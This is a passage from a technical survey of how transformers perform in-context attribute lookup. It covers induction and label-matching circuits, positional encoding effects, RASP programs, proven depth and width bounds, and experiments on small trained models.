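The pointer circuit has to copy a position, so it needs value vectors that contain positions. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the token embeddings, which puts them in the residual stream, where heads can copy them. Some other models add position vectors only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, so their heads can use positions to decide where to attend but can't copy them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* trains models of this type and rules out the pointer mechanism in them for this reason. The same reasoning applies to rotary encoding, which rotates only queries and keys, and to ALiBi, which changes only the attention scores.

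Transformers seem able to work out positions on their own, however, and could in principle use them to build pointers. *Induction heads—illustrated* mentions this possibility but reports no known evidence that it happens.

The label-matching circuit works with either kind of encoding, though its previous-token head looks quite different in each. With absolute position vectors, the head needs a separate link for every pair of neighbouring positions. With relative ones, it can reuse a single vector $r_{-1}$ that means "one place back". Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, compared the two in two-layer models. They used the trigger task from *Birth of a Transformer*. Their analysis of a single training step shows that the absolute link into position $t$ gets a strength roughly proportional to

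$$\frac{\Pr(\text{first trigger at } t-1)}{t},$$

so late positions learn slowly even when triggers do occur there. The relative link pools the evidence from all positions.

The experiments agree with this. After training on strings of 256 tokens, the relative model had stored over 90% of the desired links, while the absolute model lacked most of those beyond position 128. Wang and Sato also trained both models on strings of 128 tokens and tested them on strings of 256:

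| Encoding | Attention score, first 128 positions | Attention score, all 256 | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.55 | 0.20 | 83% | 79% |
| Relative | 0.95 | 0.93 | 87% | 90% |

Their relative version has a different weakness because it links $r_{-1}$ to each word separately. A word that never occurred in training has no link, so the previous-token head does not work for it. In a lookup, an unfamiliar value would never receive its label. The absolute version can still mark such a word. A previous-token head that ignores content, like the ALiBi head in the last section, avoids both problems.

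Wang and Sato also state that a three-layer transformer can form an induction head without any positional encoding. The extra layer can obtain positions by counting. A special start token is placed before the prompt, and a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. The sixth token therefore gives the start token 1/6 of its attention, and the seventh gives it 1/7. The head writes this fraction into the stream, and an MLP turns it into a position vector. Layers 2 and 3 then run the label-matching circuit as usual. They could also run the pointer circuit, since the stream contains the counted positions. Precision limits this method, because neighbouring fractions differ by only about one millionth around the thousandth token.

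### Matching the person as well as the attribute

The two-token matching from the last section marks each value with its person and attribute. In "Mara city Oslo ; Ivo city Rome ; query Ivo city", it adds the match scores for person and attribute to pick out "Rome".

Suppose each match is worth $s$ points and the record covers $E$ people with $A$ attributes each. The right value scores $2s$. Another $E + A - 2$ values match on one label and score $s$, and the remaining $(E-1)(A-1)$ score 0. Counting only the values, the right one gets this share of the attention:

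$$\frac{e^{2s}}{e^{2s} + (E+A-2)\,e^{s} + (E-1)(A-1)} = \frac{e^s}{e^s + E - 1}\cdot\frac{e^s}{e^s + A - 1}.$$

For three people, four attributes and 4 points per match, the right value scores 8, five values score 4 and six score 0. The right value therefore gets 2,981/3,260 of the attention, or about 0.91. This equals the chance of picking the right person, 0.965, times the chance of picking the right attribute, 0.948. Almost all the remaining attention goes to values that match only one label: 5% to Ivo's other attributes and 3.3% to other people's cities. Only 0.2% goes to values that match neither.

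Adding the two scores before the softmax makes the lookup more reliable. Suppose instead that one head matches only "Ivo" and another only "city", and both copy what they find. The first divides its output equally among Ivo's four values, and the second among the three cities. "Rome" receives 1/4 + 1/3, or 0.58. That is the highest total if all the cities differ, but if Mara and Sera both live in Oslo, "Oslo" receives 0.67 and the model predicts it instead. A single head that adds both scores would still give "Rome" 0.91.

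Marking the values gets harder when the record gives each person's name only once, as in "Mara : city Oslo , job baker ; Ivo : city Rome , job pilot". The distance from "Ivo" to his values now varies. A first-layer head can still mark them if it attends to the most recent name, but then its weights have to distinguish names from other words.

### Several attributes in one layer

A related circuit needs only one layer because each candidate's embedding already includes its attributes. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, trained attention-only transformers on the RefEx task. Given a command such as "red cylinder" and a 6-by-6 grid of objects, the model must identify the cell that holds the matching object. Each cell's embedding has one entry for colour and another for shape, so the circuit does not need a previous-token head.

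Attention also runs the other way round here. Each cell attends to the command words that describe it. Sikarwar and colleagues write the logit of cell $i$ as

$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \in \text{command}} \alpha_{ij}\, s_j,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from the cell to word $j$, and $s_j$ is the amount that word adds when a cell attends to it. For the command "red cylinder", the cell with the red cylinder gets two large terms, a red circle or a blue cylinder gets one, and a green square gets none. A language model, in which tokens cannot look ahead, could use this arrangement only if the request came before the record.

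Sharper attention does not always help in this circuit. Suppose a match scores $m$, everything else scores 0, and both words have the same $s_j$. At $m = 3$, 53% of the attention goes to the command words in a full match and 37% in a half match. This difference exists only because the other tokens absorb some attention, and it almost disappears at $m = 10$, where both shares exceed 99.8%.

One layer with one head scored 100% on commands of two attributes, and also on commands of three, including relative size as in "small red circle". It also scored 100% on combinations held out of training, which is consistent with the network matching each attribute separately. However, the model at first did poorly when the target was a green square, which had appeared in training only as a distractor. Sikarwar and colleagues removed about 75% of these distractors and retrained the model, and accuracy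 rose to 100%, so the network can also learn something about a specific combination. On commands that relate two objects, such as one with the same colour as another, a single layer reached 31.9% and two layers reached 99.4%.

To explain the two-attribute model, the researchers computed the query-key product for every pair of tokens and wrote a simplified matrix by hand. The learned and handmade matrices have the same visible pattern, with high values where a command word fits an object. The researchers compared them by eye, without a similarity score, and some resemblance was inevitable because they derived the handmade matrix from the learned one. The handmade weights solve every test split perfectly, which proves that the mechanism is sufficient. Some training runs ended with negative $s_j$ and a correspondingly different attention matrix, so the exact weights vary between runs, though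 the idea stays the same.

### When the request is not the last word

So far the prompt has ended with the attribute's name. If it instead ends in "query city answer", the final token does not identify the attribute, so the network first has to bring "city" to position 12.

When the request is always one place back, the label-matching circuit needs only a small change. Its previous-token head has already written "city" into the slot at position 12, so the induction head can build its query from that slot instead of from the token itself. But position 12 also carries the mark "city", so it matches its own query and takes half of the attention. Subtracting a score for the head's own position, as in the pointer circuit, removes this false match.

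If other words can come between the request and the final position, the network has to search for the request. Layer 1 marks each token with the token before it. In layer 2, the final position attends to the token marked "query" and copies "city". Layer 3 matches "city" against the labels, so the circuit needs one more layer than before. A head whose weights already encode the attribute names can avoid the extra layer by attending directly to the most recent name. The slot circuit also needs an extra step, so it goes from one layer to at least two.

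### Lookup as a program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. `select` compares keys with queries and decides which positions each position attends to. `aggregate` averages the values there. Ordinary arithmetic at each position stands for the MLP. The pointer circuit takes two lines:

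```
label  = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <), indices);
answer = aggregate(select(indices, label + 1, ==), tokens);
```

The first line finds earlier copies of the current token and returns their position. The condition `<` keeps the token from matching itself. RASP counts positions from 0, so at the end of the Mara prompt `label` is 3, and the second line reads "Oslo" at position 4. The second line uses the result of the first, which is why the circuit needs two layers. The label-matching circuit is just as short:

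```
prev   = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens);
answer = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens);
```

The two programs differ mainly in where they shift by one: the pointer program does it after the match and the other before it.

RASP leaves out the softmax and makes each selection all or nothing, so joining two conditions with `and` gives an exact match on person and attribute, where a real head reaches 0.91. RASP also shows a problem that a network would have if it stored each position as a single number. If "city" is at positions 3 and 6, `label` is their average, 4.5, and no token is at the next position, 5.5. A one-hot pointer avoids this because the average of two one-hot vectors still has two separate peaks.

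### What breaks each circuit

The table lists what each single-label circuit outputs when the Mara prompt changes. Both slot circuits use the table of places learned from the original layout.

| Change to the prompt | Slot by position | Slot by distance | Label matching | Pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "city Oslo" moves to the front | Mara | Mara | Oslo | Oslo |
| One extra word at the start | city | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo |
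| One extra word before "query" | Oslo | ; | Oslo | Oslo |
| A colon after every label | city | ; | : | : |
| "city Lima" replaces "job baker" | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo or Lima | Oslo or Lima |

Extra text can still cause errors in the two circuits on the right if it contains the label. After the opening "this city is old", they would treat "is" as a second value for "city". The circuit that matches two labels is more robust, because a second "city" that belongs to someone else causes no error. It has the same problem as the others only when both labels repeat, as in "Ivo city Rome ; Ivo city Lima".

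Wang and Sato worked out what the label-matching circuit does with such conflicts. When its attention is sharp, the logit of a candidate $v$ after the label $q$ is approximately

$$\log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\,\frac{n_v}{\sum_{v'} n_{v'}}.$$

Here $\pi(v \mid q)$ is how often $v$ followed $q$ in training, $n_v$ is how often it does so in the prompt, and $\tau$ is the strength of the copying. The order of the entries has no effect. When prompts paired a capital city with two different wrong partners, a trained model predicted the first partner more often as its share of the prompt grew, and its preference switched when the two counts were nearly equal. This rule is wrong for an updated record, because two old entries would outweigh one new one.

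The last two columns of the table are identical, so none of these changes can distinguish label matching from the pointer circuit, but activation patching can. The patch takes what layer 1 writes at the final position on the prompt "name Mara ; job baker ; city Oslo ; query city" and inserts it at the same place in a run on the original prompt. In the pointer circuit, the saved vector refers to position 7, so layer 2 reads position 8 and the answer changes from "Oslo" to "baker". In the label-matching circuit, layer 1 writes "query" at the final position in both runs, so the answer remains "Oslo".

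## What has been proved about layers, heads and width

A lookup task can grow in several ways, each of which demands more of a different part of the network. With a longer record, more tokens compete for attention. With a larger set of attribute names, the weights must store more. Some answers combine several values, and others depend on an earlier lookup, as in "the city of Mara's manager".

Most of the theorems are about representation, meaning whether any choice of weights solves a task. Training can fail to find such weights even when they exist, so a proof that a small network is enough does not show that a trained one will work.

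### Why one small layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer can find values by their labels only if its size grows in proportion to the prompt's length. They measure size as $hmp$, the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits of precision per number. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to solve a problem together.

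In the INDEX problem, Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a position $i^*$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, her message has to let him recover any of them. If it were shorter than $k$ bits, two different strings would share a message, and Bob would give the wrong answer for one of them at a position where they differ.

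Now suppose that a one-layer transformer can do label lookup. Alice and Bob use it to solve INDEX by writing a prompt together:

$$(e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?).$$

Alice fills in the values $f_i$, and Bob fills in the labels $e_i$, writing "?" at his position $i^*$ and 0 everywhere else. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's position is 2, the prompt reads "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The last "?" is the query, and the correct output is the token after the earlier "?", which is Alice's second bit.

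In a single layer, the score between the final "?" and any other token depends only on those two tokens and their positions. Let $w_j$ be the exponential of that score and $v_j$ the value vector at position $j$. A head's output at the end of the prompt is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{values}} w_j v_j + \sum_{\text{labels}} w_j v_j}{\sum_{\text{values}} w_j + \sum_{\text{labels}} w_j},$$

with the final "?" counted among the labels. Alice can compute both sums over values, and Bob can compute both sums over labels. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of her total weight. Rounding these numbers to $3p$ bits keeps the error within the network's own precision, so the whole message takes at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Bob adds his own sums, runs the rest of the network and reads off the answer. But INDEX needs at least $k$ bits, and the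 prompt has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, so

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The theorem allows queries, keys and value vectors to be arbitrary functions of a token and its position, and allows any computation after the attention step, so a bigger MLP doesn't help. Adding a second layer does help. Once a previous-token head has run, the vector at each value also contains its label, so it combines Alice's information with Bob's, and neither can compute the next layer's sums alone. Two layers are then enough, with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length, and precision that grows only with $\log n$.

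The bound is weak for short records. Two heads, vectors of 48 numbers and 32 bits per number give $hmp = 3{,}072$, so the theorem hardly limits a one-layer model on records with a dozen attributes. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an oversized single layer could work. The layer puts each token in its own block of one very long vector, attends evenly to all tokens, and uses the MLP to do the search. Trained one-layer models fail on problems much smaller than those the theorem rules out, as Bietti and colleagues' models did on the trigger task.

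The bound does not apply to lookup by slot, because the final token itself determines the position. In the communication version, the query would depend on $i^*$, which only Bob has, so Alice could not compute her sums in advance. If Bob may speak first, INDEX requires little communication, since he sends $i^*$ in about $\log_2 k$ bits and Alice replies with one. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that one layer can return the token at a stated position in a sequence of up to $N$ tokens, with width and precision that grow only with $\log N$.

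Their construction gives every position a vector whose dot product is at least 3/4 with itself and at most 1/4 with any other. Multiplying the query by $\eta$ puts at least

$$\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}}$$

of the attention on the right position. This reaches 3/4 at $\eta = 2\ln(3N)$, or about 16 for a thousand tokens, and an MLP can then recover the token exactly. For a record with a fixed layout, the only addition is a table that turns "city" into 5. When the layout varies, Bhattamishra and colleagues show that two layers of logarithmic size are enough to match labels.

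*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers also suffice when the label is a phrase of any length. Earlier constructions for matching the last several tokens used either a third layer or more heads for longer phrases.

### How sharply attention has to focus

With the right number of layers, the circuit still has to pick one position out of $n$. If the matching position scores $b$ and the other $n-1$ score 0, the softmax gives the match a weight of

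$$w = \frac{e^b}{e^b + n - 1}.$$

With $b = 5$, this is 0.93 for 12 positions and 0.55 for 120. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so only the gap between the match's score and the others matters. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, states the formula in terms of this gap, as a lower bound that holds whenever the match's score exceeds every other score by at least $b$.

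Solving for $b$ gives the score needed for a given weight:

$$b = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

To keep 95% of the attention on the match, $b$ has to be 5.3 for 12 positions, 7.7 for 120 and 12.3 for 12,000. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required $b$ by about 2.3. This increase is easy to achieve if the weights can change, but a network with fixed weights has a largest possible score, so its attention on the right token falls towards zero as the prompt grows. Training on short records does not reward making that score much larger than short records require.

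The answer can still be right with a weight of 0.55. If a head copies every token equally well, "Oslo" gets 148 times as much attention as any single rival at $b = 5$, and it is outweighed only when many rivals add to the same output. In the Mara format, each attribute adds a semicolon, so a record with 149 attributes has enough semicolons to outweigh "Oslo" together. A head that copies names but not punctuation avoids this problem and can still answer correctly when attention is much more diluted.

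A network can raise $b$ by enlarging the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ or by making the head wider. Adler's construction keeps the entries at a fixed size and relies on width. After division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the width of a head's queries and keys, its score gap is about $\sqrt{d_k}/2$, so the width must grow with the square of the logarithm of the length. Adler calls this growth unavoidable under standard scaling, but larger weights would remove the need for it.

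### How much width the stored links need

The width of the queries and keys also limits how many relations a head can store. Adler studies this with a task called relational graph recognition, which has $m$ items and $m'$ one-way links between them. The links are fixed in advance, so the weights have to store them. Each input is a selection of the items, and for each selected item the layer must identify which of the other selected items it links to.

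In label lookup, the items could be attribute names and the marks that a previous-token head leaves on values, with each name linked to its mark. Then $m'$ counts all the names the model can recognise across prompts, even if a particular record contains only a few of them.

The resource in question is the total key dimension $D_K = h\,d_k$, the combined width of all heads' keys. A counting argument gives a lower bound. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the query and key matrices contain $2dD_K$ numbers. With a fixed number of bits for each, the number of possible weight settings is at most 2 to a power proportional to $dD_K$. Each setting can recover only one graph, and there are $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ graphs with $m'$ links. So a design that can store any such graph needs, up to a constant,

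$$D_K \ge \frac{m'}{d}\log\frac{m^2}{m'}.$$

Adler also proves a version for real-valued weights, provided that their size has a limit and there is a fixed margin between "link" and "no link". For graphs in which every item has exactly one outgoing and one incoming link, the lower bound and the constructions compare as follows, again up to constants:

| Case | Total key dimension |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any design | $(m/d)\log m$ |
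| Many heads, highest score wins | $(m/d)\log m$ |
| Many heads with softmax | $(m/d)(\log m)^2$ |
| One head, same method, highest score wins | $(m/d)^2\log m$ |

The last row is much larger than the second when there are many more items than dimensions, even though each item has a single target and no head ever needs to attend to two places. This is because the embeddings of $m$ items cannot all be orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so a head selecting one item also picks up traces of others. If the head stores links for $B$ items, the noise in its scores grows like $(B/d)\sqrt{d_k\log m}$, while the signal grows like $d_k$. The signal exceeds the noise only if $d_k$ is at least about $(B/d)^2\log m$.

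One head that serves all the items has $B = m$ and therefore needs $(m/d)^2\log m$ dimensions. Splitting the items among $m/d$ heads leaves $d$ items for each, and a width of about $\log m$ per head is enough. For 512 items in 64 dimensions, the split reduces the total width by roughly a factor of eight. With softmax, sharp attention requires extra width, which offsets part of this reduction.

This works only if the heads compete, because adding their raw scores would make several narrow heads equivalent to one wide head. Adler's comparison also holds only for this method of construction, so a single head constructed differently might do better.

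The lower bound covers arbitrary graphs, so how far it applies to lookup depends on the links. In exact label matching, the links are far from arbitrary. If the previous-token head marks every value in the same way, one rule (undo the marking and compare) works for all labels, and a width of order $\log m$ is enough to distinguish them. The links are arbitrary when the weights must store a separate fact for each label, such as that "city" means slot 5 or that "town" should match "city".

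Adler's experiments agree well with the theory. In the basic version, only the query and key matrices and a decision threshold were trainable. There were 64 to 512 items in 16 to 64 dimensions, with 16 items in each input. As $D_K$ increased, performance jumped from poor to nearly perfect within a narrow range. The smallest successful $D_K$ was close to $1.19\,(m\log m)/d$, and the best number of heads rose roughly in line with $m/d$. On denser graphs, the smallest successful $D_K$ followed the number of links more closely than the number of items.

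A more realistic test used a full one-layer transformer with frozen GPT-2 embeddings for 6,144 common tokens. The model had to store a successor for each query token in its weights. The prompt paired that successor with another token, which was the answer. Each pair occupied a single position, as the sum of two embeddings, so one layer could find the successor and the answer together, and the communication bound did not apply. At $D_K = 512$, models with several heads reached close to perfect accuracy. From $D_K = 256$ upwards, the accuracy of single-head models either collapsed to almost zero or got stuck near 81%. The collapses look like training failures, so this experiment cannot show whether one wide head is unable to represent the solution or only failed to learn it.

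### When an answer combines several values

Adler's heads divide up a store of links. Yu and colleagues prove a different result about the number of heads, and it is easy to misread as a claim about the number of attributes. Their targets have the form

$$H(X) = F_0(z_1, \dots, z_D), \qquad z_i = \min_{t \in S_i} f_i\bigl(x(t)\bigr).$$

Each $f_i$ is a fixed criterion, $S_i$ is a fixed set containing at least a quarter of the $T$ positions, and $F_0$ combines the $D$ results into one output. For example, the sum of the largest and smallest numbers in a list has $D = 2$.

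With $D$ heads, one layer can assign a head to each criterion. The number of parameters needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows like $1/\varepsilon^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ does not depend on the length of the input. With only $s < D$ heads of width $n$, the feed-forward part needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{k}$ parameters, where

$$k = \frac{T/4 - s - D + 1}{(n+1)s + 1} - 1.$$

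The exponent rises linearly with $T$. With too few heads, at least one criterion has no head focused on its minimum. Many inputs with different answers then produce almost the same attention output, and the MLP has to distinguish them. A single head at least as wide as the whole input is an exception, because it can pass the whole input to the MLP, as described earlier.

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on a sum of four maxima, $y = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\max_t a_i^\top x(t)$, with one-layer models and eight dimensions per head. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the variance of the targets:

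| Heads | 8 positions | 128 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 0.0147 |
| 3 | 0.00069 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.000061 | 0.0000052 |
| 5 | 0.000034 | 0.0000040 |

Longer inputs are harder for models with fewer than four heads, but not for models with four or more. The models with more heads were also wider, but the same change appeared when the researchers held the total width near 32. The results fit the idea behind the theorem better than its exact bound. For three heads of width 8, $k$ is positive only when $T$ exceeds 136, so the bound doesn't constrain the three-head models in the table.

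Asking for Mara's city is a different kind of task because the answer depends on only one attribute. In Yu and colleagues' model, the query vector is a trained constant, so each head always looks for the same thing. In lookup, the query changes with the request, so one head can fetch the city in one prompt and the job in the next. Going from 3 attributes to 300 therefore does not increase $D$. Asking for the sum of Mara's rent, food and travel costs would increase it, because the layer would have to fetch three numbers at once.

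The paper also tests two-layer models on a task closer to choosing, in which they pick the passage that answers a search query from up to 64 candidates. With 64 candidates, increasing the number of heads from one to twelve raised accuracy from 15% to 99% on training data but lowered it from 13% to 9% on new data. The extra heads, which also made the model wider, helped it fit the training examples without improving its ability to choose.

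### Lookups that depend on other lookups

A model has to find Ivo before it can find Oslo when it looks up the city of Mara's manager in "Mara manager Ivo ; Ivo city Oslo". Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studies a version of this task without attribute names. The prompt contains the pairs $x_0x_1, x_1x_2, \ldots, x_{D-1}x_D$, with later steps placed earlier, and ends with $x_0$. The answer is $x_D$. For example, $D$ is 2 in "Ivo Oslo ; Mara Ivo ; Mara", while an ordinary lookup has $D = 1$. Muşat uses the term "conditional retrieval" for a chain whose steps depend on more than one earlier item, such as a person and an attribute, but the theorem and the trained circuits concern the plain version.

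The theorem states that $t$ layers cannot bring $x_D$ to the final position if $t < \log_3(2D)$. It rests on two assumptions about attention:

- A position can attend to another only if the two already share some information.
- When it does, it receives everything stored there.

The proof lines up the relevant positions along the chain: the final $x_0$, the earlier $x_0$, the $x_1$ beside it, the other $x_1$, and so on. Neighbours in this line either share a token or belong to the same pair. Each position starts with two pieces of information, its token and its pair's location. In each layer, a position can merge its stretch of the chain with overlapping stretches on both sides, so after $t$ layers it holds at most $3^t + 1$ consecutive pieces. A stretch that reaches $x_D$ from the final position contains at least $2D + 1$ pieces, so $3^t \ge 2D$.

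This bound requires at least two layers for $D = 3$ and at least four for $D = 40$. It is loose, allowing one layer for an ordinary lookup ($D = 1$), where the label-matching circuit uses two. The same assumptions give a tighter bound because the final position is at the end of the chain and can gain information from only one side. After $t$ layers it has reached at most $(3^t-1)/2$ steps along the chain, and $x_D$ is $2D$ steps away. The model therefore needs $3^t \ge 4D + 1$, which means at least two layers for $D = 1$ and three for $D = 3$.

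Muşat's theorem depends heavily on its first assumption. A head that attends evenly to everything needs no shared information, and in a wide enough network it could collect the entire prompt in one layer. The assumption rules this out, whereas the communication argument allows it and shows how large the network would have to be. Muşat's conclusion that a transformer cannot solve a chain without the minimum number of layers therefore holds for this model of attention, not for every transformer. The theorem also ignores the rule that tokens cannot look ahead, but that rule can only make the task harder.

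Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, find the same logarithmic growth with a more general model of attention. Their task repeats the induction step $k$ times, each time jumping from a token to whatever followed its previous occurrence. A network with $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers, one head per layer and constant width can do this, so six layers are enough for 16 jumps. Depth grows slowly because the network processes all positions in parallel. Once every position has the result of four jumps, one more layer can combine two such results to get the result of eight. Their proof that efficient transformers need logarithmic depth relies on a widely used conjecture about parallel computing. The transformers they trained followed the same pattern.

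Muşat trained three models with 12 layers and one head per layer, and all three learned chains with $D = 3$. Each used four heads, although three are enough, and most of the other heads did nothing useful. In all three models, the first useful head linked the two tokens of each pair, much like a previous-token head. The later heads differed from model to model.

To check the circuits, Muşat replaced every useful head's attention pattern with an idealised one and gave the idle heads even or self-directed attention. The mean squared error rose from below 0.01 but stayed under 0.05. Then removing a useful path raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for the first head, where it stayed at or below 0.1. Removing the first head had less effect because its main role is to influence where the later heads attend, and their patterns were already fixed by hand.

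The models learned these circuits only when the training targets included every token along the chain. Muşat trained 64 models with these targets and another 64 with only the last token as the target, using one to eight layers and eight heads per layer. With only the last token as the target, every model failed on chains with $D = 3$, with a loss above 0.7. Each prompt contained four chains of random vectors, and predicting the average of their four end points would give a loss of 0.75, so these models had learned little more than which tokens were possible answers. The deeper models failed even though they had enough layers and heads to represent the four-head circuits.

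With intermediate targets, the models learned the steps in order. In a 24-layer model trained on $D = 4$, an induction circuit in layers 14 and 21 appeared abruptly after about 450 passes through the data. Heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 then built on it, each adding one more step. The model thus used a new layer for each further step, although the theory allows depth to grow much more slowly. Muşat suggests that ordinary text similarly provides tasks ranging from easier to harder, which would help explain why large language models could follow chains of up to five equations almost perfectly without special training.

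## What small transformers learn when trained on lookup tasks

The direct way to check whether training finds the hand-built circuits is to train small models on lookup tasks and take them apart.

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, a web report by a single author, trains small transformers on attribute lookup with prompts such as "Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo", followed by an arrow. The models have two layers with two heads each, MLPs and rotary encoding. There are 16 names and 16 values, and the pairs come in random order, so a head that always reads the same slot would usually be wrong.

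### Six models and the heads they rely on

The author trained six models for 150 epochs (passes through the data). Three of them saw only prompts with three pairs. The others began with two pairs, moved to a mixture after epoch 30, and saw only three pairs from epoch 61. All six answered essentially every three-pair test prompt correctly, and they did almost as well with four pairs, which none of them had seen in training:

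| Training | Seed | Accuracy with four pairs | Most damaging ablation | Best head for attending | Best head for copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs first | 0 | 100% | Layer 1, head 0: −81 points | Layer 2, head 1 | Layer 2, head 1 |
| Two pairs first | 1 | 99.7% | Layer 1, head 0: −45 points | Layer 2, head 1 | Layer 2, head 1 |
| Two pairs first | 2 | 98.0% | Layer 2, head 0: −79 points | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 0 |
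| Three pairs only | 0 | 99.9% | Layer 1, head 0: −70 points | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 1 |
| Three pairs only | 1 | 99.9% | Layer 1, head 0: −73 points | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 0 |
| Three pairs only | 2 | 100% | Layer 1, head 1: −68 points | Layer 2, head 0 | Layer 2, head 0 |

In every run except the one that lost 45 points, the ablation left accuracy between 19% and 32%, no better than picking one of three values at random.

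In all six runs, a layer 2 head did the retrieval, and in five of them the model depended most on a head in layer 1. The label-matching circuit would produce this pattern. Because the prompt ends with an arrow, a previous-token head would both mark "cedar" with "Ivo" and bring "Ivo" from the query to the arrow, so removing it would destroy both sides of the match. But the author describes the layer 1 head only as a "support" head, so the resemblance suggests this circuit without establishing it.

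The study's main claim is that the same roles recur across runs but different heads fill them. Some of this variation follows from the architecture. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so it means little that head 0 does a job in one run and head 1 does it in another. It is more informative that one run depended most on a layer 2 head, and that another split attending and copying between two heads. The recurring order of the layers is also weaker evidence than it looks, as the author acknowledges, because a model with only four heads has few places to put a two-step computation.

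In a transformer with more than two layers, an induction circuit can form in different pairs of layers. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained three-layer models with one head per layer and found circuits that used layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. When the researchers varied two of the starting weights, the circuit that the model learned changed, sometimes abruptly. It was not always the one with the largest starting weights, because the circuits interact. For instance, strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3 could hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, so that the model learned the one in layers 1 and 2.

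### The missing slot number

By the end of training, the name in the query and the selected value could be read almost perfectly from the models' internal vectors, but the number of the matching slot could not. Its average score was 0.46 for models that began with two pairs and 0.53 for the others, and no run reached the study's threshold of 0.85. Even so, interventions on the slot reliably affected the answers in four of the six runs. The author concludes that matching is a real step, but spread over many components.

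The hand-built circuits suggest a simpler explanation for the weak readings. In the label-matching circuit, the match exists only as an attention pattern in layer 2, and the head writes "cedar" into the residual stream rather than "second pair", so there is no slot number to read. A pointer circuit would have to write a position into the stream before it could fetch the value. The weak readings therefore fit label matching better than pointers, although the study was not designed to compare the two.

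Starting with two pairs seemed to make the matching step cleaner. The interventions on the slot passed the threshold in all three runs that started this way, but in only one of the three that used three pairs throughout. With three seeds in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

A separate model, trained on symbols instead of words, handled longer prompts much worse than the six word models did. Its prompts looked like "K3 V4 ; K1 V7 ; K5 V0 ; Q K5", drawn from eight possible keys and eight possible values. Accuracy on new prompts was 95.6% with three pairs and 72.8% with four, and the average margin in favour of the correct answer fell from 11.8 to 4.8. This model's vectors had 48 numbers instead of 64, and it was trained on 5,000 prompts instead of at least 30,000. Any of these differences, or the change in vocabulary, could have caused the drop.

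### Spare heads

When a layer has more heads, several of them can learn the same operation. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in two-layer attention-only models with eight heads in the second layer. Each training sequence showed two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary tag, and then repeated one of the pictures. The model had to output the repeated picture's tag. The pictures correspond to attribute names and the tags to values. There were 50 characters and five tags, and the pairings changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorise them.

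The model reached 99.99% accuracy and handled characters it had never seen. All eight heads in layer 2 behaved like induction heads to some extent. Ablating the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any other made almost no difference.

The researchers then switched off all of layer 2 except one head. The model scored 98% with only the strongest head, and about 98% with only the other seven. The heads add their contributions to the same answer, so the rest can compensate for a missing one. Layer 1 contained three previous-token heads, and each could provide input to at least one of the strongest induction heads. These connections were many-to-many, unlike the single chain in the hand-built circuit.

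This helps explain why single ablations did so much more damage in the six models with four heads, which had few spares.

The extra heads were not necessary for the task. When Singh and colleagues kept only one layer 2 head active throughout training, the model took longer but still learned the task almost perfectly, whichever head they chose.

### Why accuracy rises suddenly

Singh and colleagues' model stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time before it learned to match. It had learned to choose one of the two tags in the prompt, but not which one. A pilot run in *Retrieval Motif Emergence* followed a similar pattern. At epoch 23 it scored 26.5% on prompts with four pairs, hardly better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four values at random. At epoch 28 it scored 83%.

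A circuit made of parts that are useless alone can produce this kind of jump. Singh and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model that learns a product of three vectors. The idea is already visible with three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should be 1. If the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, gradient descent pushes $a$ upwards with a strength of

$$(1-abc)\,bc.$$

When all three numbers are 0.1, this is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9. So each part learns slowly until the others are in place, and then they all speed up together.

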